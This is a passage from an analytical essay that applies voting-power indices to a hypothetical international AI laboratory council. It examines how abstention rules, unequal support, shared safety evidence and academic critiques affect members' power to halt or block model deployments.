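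Rules that count all votes allow what Vermeule calls strategic ambiguity. A member can help defeat a motion by staying away, then claim it had other business. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham condemned this kind of absence as a way of escaping responsibility. Vermeule replies that it can be useful if the pressure on a member comes from a narrow interest. For instance, a small state that depended on A's chips might find it easier to miss a deployment vote than to oppose A openly. In a vote to halt work, however, a state that stays away helps the work continue without having to defend it.

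Deployments should therefore probably require a share of all votes, so that no member's absence makes a release easier. For halts, there is a fair case for counting only votes cast, with a quorum, because some governments may be unable to respond in time in an emergency. A member that opposes a halt can still protect itself by voting no. If A does so, D and E again have 20 votes out of 100 and the halt fails.

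Existing bodies treat abstention differently. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) explains that in the EU Council an abstention has the effect of a yes under unanimity and of a no under qualified majority. The IMF's rule counts only votes cast, but Leech ignored this because he wanted to measure a priori power, so his IMF figures describe a board on which everybody votes.

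If a threshold is a share of all votes, the two-option method still works, because an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Suppose each of the five members is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. Each then votes yes with a probability of one third, and the chance of passing falls from 0.75 to 0.506 for a halt and from 0.219 to 0.07 for a deployment. If the threshold is a share of only the votes cast, the analyst has to treat abstention as a third option and list all 243 possible divisions of the five members.

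### Unequal chances of support

Das and Rezek consider it a basic flaw that the usual indices depend on one probability model. Coleman's indices are probabilities conditional on the motion failing or passing, so an analyst can recalculate them for any set of probabilities that members will support the motion. The next table gives the recalculated power to initiate a halt, still on the assumption that members vote independently.

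| Each member's chance of supporting a halt | Chance that the halt passes | A: initiate | B: initiate | C, D and E, each: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.283 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.045 |

A can order a halt alone, so its figure does not change. B and the small members need partners, who are harder to find when few members favour a halt. B can turn a failed halt into a successful one only if at least one of C, D and E already supports it. B's 0.75 is therefore a poor guide to what it could do in a year when most governments want the work to continue.

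Blocking power shrinks in the same way when support for a deployment is common. If each member supports a deployment with probability 0.9, A's power to prevent it stays at 1, but B's falls from 0.714 to 0.244, C's and D's from 0.429 to 0.160, and E's from 0.143 to 0.076.

Members may also differ in how likely they are to support a halt. If A's chance of supporting one is 0.05, because its own companies rely on the laboratory, and the others' is 0.2, the chance that a halt passes falls from 0.283 to 0.149. A's power to initiate is still 1 and B's is still 0.429. But B's power to prevent a halt is now 0.613, about twice A's 0.301, because A rarely supports the halts that pass and most of them depend on B. When all members have equal chances, every member with swings has the same ratio of power to prevent to power to initiate. This no longer holds when their chances differ, so Coleman's two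 indices can rank the members differently within a single vote.

### Members that see the same evidence

Independence is the least realistic part of the assumption for a laboratory. The members would receive the same test results, perhaps from the same evaluators, and an alarming result would influence all of them at once.

Suppose the shared evidence is alarming half of the time and reassuring the other half. Each member supports a halt with probability 0.95 if the evidence is alarming and 0.05 if it is reassuring. Averaged over both cases, each member still votes yes half of the time, as in Coleman's model. But B's chance of being decisive falls from 0.375 to 0.071, and the chance for each of C, D and E falls from 0.125 to 0.024.

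This happens because members now tend to vote the same way. When the evidence is alarming, nearly all of them support the halt, and it would pass even if any one of them opposed it. When the evidence is reassuring, hardly any support it, so one more vote from B or a small member is seldom enough. A's vote still has a 0.5 chance of deciding the outcome, but only because A can halt the work by itself when nobody else wants to.

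In this model the threshold also matters less than the indices suggest. With alarming evidence, a halt passes almost every time at a threshold of 30 votes and 94 percent of the time at 75. If the evidence is ambiguous and each member is as likely to support a halt as not, it passes 75 percent of the time at the lower threshold and 22 percent at the higher one. A low threshold is therefore most useful when members disagree about what the evidence means. When they agree, whoever chooses the tests and reports the results may have more influence than any voter, and no index of voting power measures that influence.

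### Whether indices without preferences explain anything

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) made a sharper version of this argument in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* They objected that the indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that no index can capture the strategic side of EU procedures, above all who sets the agenda. They considered these faults "congenital" and proposed modelling each actor's aims and moves directly.

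Lane and Berg (1999), in *Relevance of Voting Power*, defended the indices as a tool for analysing constitutions. According to Felsenthal and Machover, they argued that such analysis should go behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing who will benefit from them. Felsenthal and Machover agree, and add that governments' preferences change too often to build a constitution around. Britain and Spain, for example, might be far apart on fishing and close together on the next question. Felsenthal and Machover regard a priori power as a benchmark, and particular preferences and alliances as adding to or subtracting from each member's power.

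In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis replied that treating all "states of the world" as equally likely does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on how one divides them up. If all 32 coalitions are equally likely, for example, a halt passes with a probability of 0.75 and a deployment with a probability of 0.219. If instead every number of supporters from zero to five is equally likely, and so is every coalition of a given size, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.333. An analyst who knows nothing about how the members will vote has no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

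Leech's defence relies on each voter's rights, not on ignorance. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, answer that treating all voters equally is not the same as treating all combinations of votes equally. A model can give every voter the same chance of voting yes and still make neighbours likely to vote alike. This seems right, and it exposes a serious weakness in Leech's argument, because the right to vote either way shows only that every combination is possible, not that all combinations deserve the same weight.

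Gelman and colleagues also tested the assumption on election results. If people voted independently and at random, four times as many voters would halve the typical percentage margin. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the fitted curve implied that this increase reduced a state's margin by only about a fifth. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, didn't fit the assumption either.

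To find out why, they removed the national swing from each election and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The margins then followed the random-voting pattern almost exactly. Real elections depart from it because opinions shift together across states, regions and whole countries.

These tests cover mass elections, so they provide little direct evidence about a council of five or nine governments, where an analyst would have far fewer votes to study. But Gelman and colleagues identify a mechanism, a common influence on many voters, that shared safety evidence would also create in a laboratory.

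The political scientist William Riker tested whether politicians try to gain the kind of power that an index measures. According to Leech and Leech, he followed deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and found no sign that they gained power by moving. Leech and Leech consider the test inconclusive because Riker divided each party's Shapley–Shubik index by its number of deputies, which does not measure a deputy's power, and because few of the moves involved the large parties.

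A measure of power can combine members' preferences with the voting rules. Felsenthal and Machover discuss one by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues in which each member has a preferred policy and votes for whichever is closer to it, the proposal or the status quo. A member's power is how much closer outcomes are, on average, to its preferred policy than to a powerless member's. If the model gives no policy an advantage over another and the preferences are independent, the result is the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. An analyst can then add what is known about the members and see how the figures change. The difficulty is choosing the preferences, since the results depend heavily on them.

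Garrett and Tsebelis are right about prediction. Coleman's indices are unsuitable for forecasting how often a laboratory would halt its work, or for explaining why it released a particular model. The figures for B alone show how unstable the indices are. B's power to initiate a halt is 0.75 under the standard assumption, 0.429 or 0.136 when support is rarer, and zero if C, D and E form a bloc.

The indices are more useful for comparing draft rules before anyone knows what the members will disagree about. Even then, drafters should account for facts that are likely to last, such as an alliance, a rivalry or one member's dominance in chips. They can calculate the a priori figures first, then repeat the calculation for the two or three alliances they consider most likely. Findings that a member has a veto or can act alone are the most reliable, because they do not depend on the probabilities.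 A finding that a member has some power is less reliable, since other members can remove that power by voting together, as B's case shows.

### Bodies that rarely vote

A further objection is that the members of a laboratory, like those of the IMF, might rarely vote. Leech reported in 2002 that the IMF's Executive Board avoided formal votes to prevent confrontation. He argued that voting strength still shapes the bargaining, and compared the IMF to a company whose large shareholders seldom vote but still influence the managers. Governments also behave as if votes matter. Japan, for example, campaigned for a larger share.

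The argument is plausible, but it supports some of the figures better than others. In negotiations, everyone understands the threat of a veto. It is harder to see how a state could bargain with a power to prevent of 0.429 instead of 0.333, because the difference appears only across many hypothetical votes. Its negotiators would need to know which partners would give it enough votes to block the proposal under discussion.

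Consensus also takes time, and training or operation continues while members discuss a halt. A laboratory that worked by consensus would therefore still need a halt vote that members could call at short notice.
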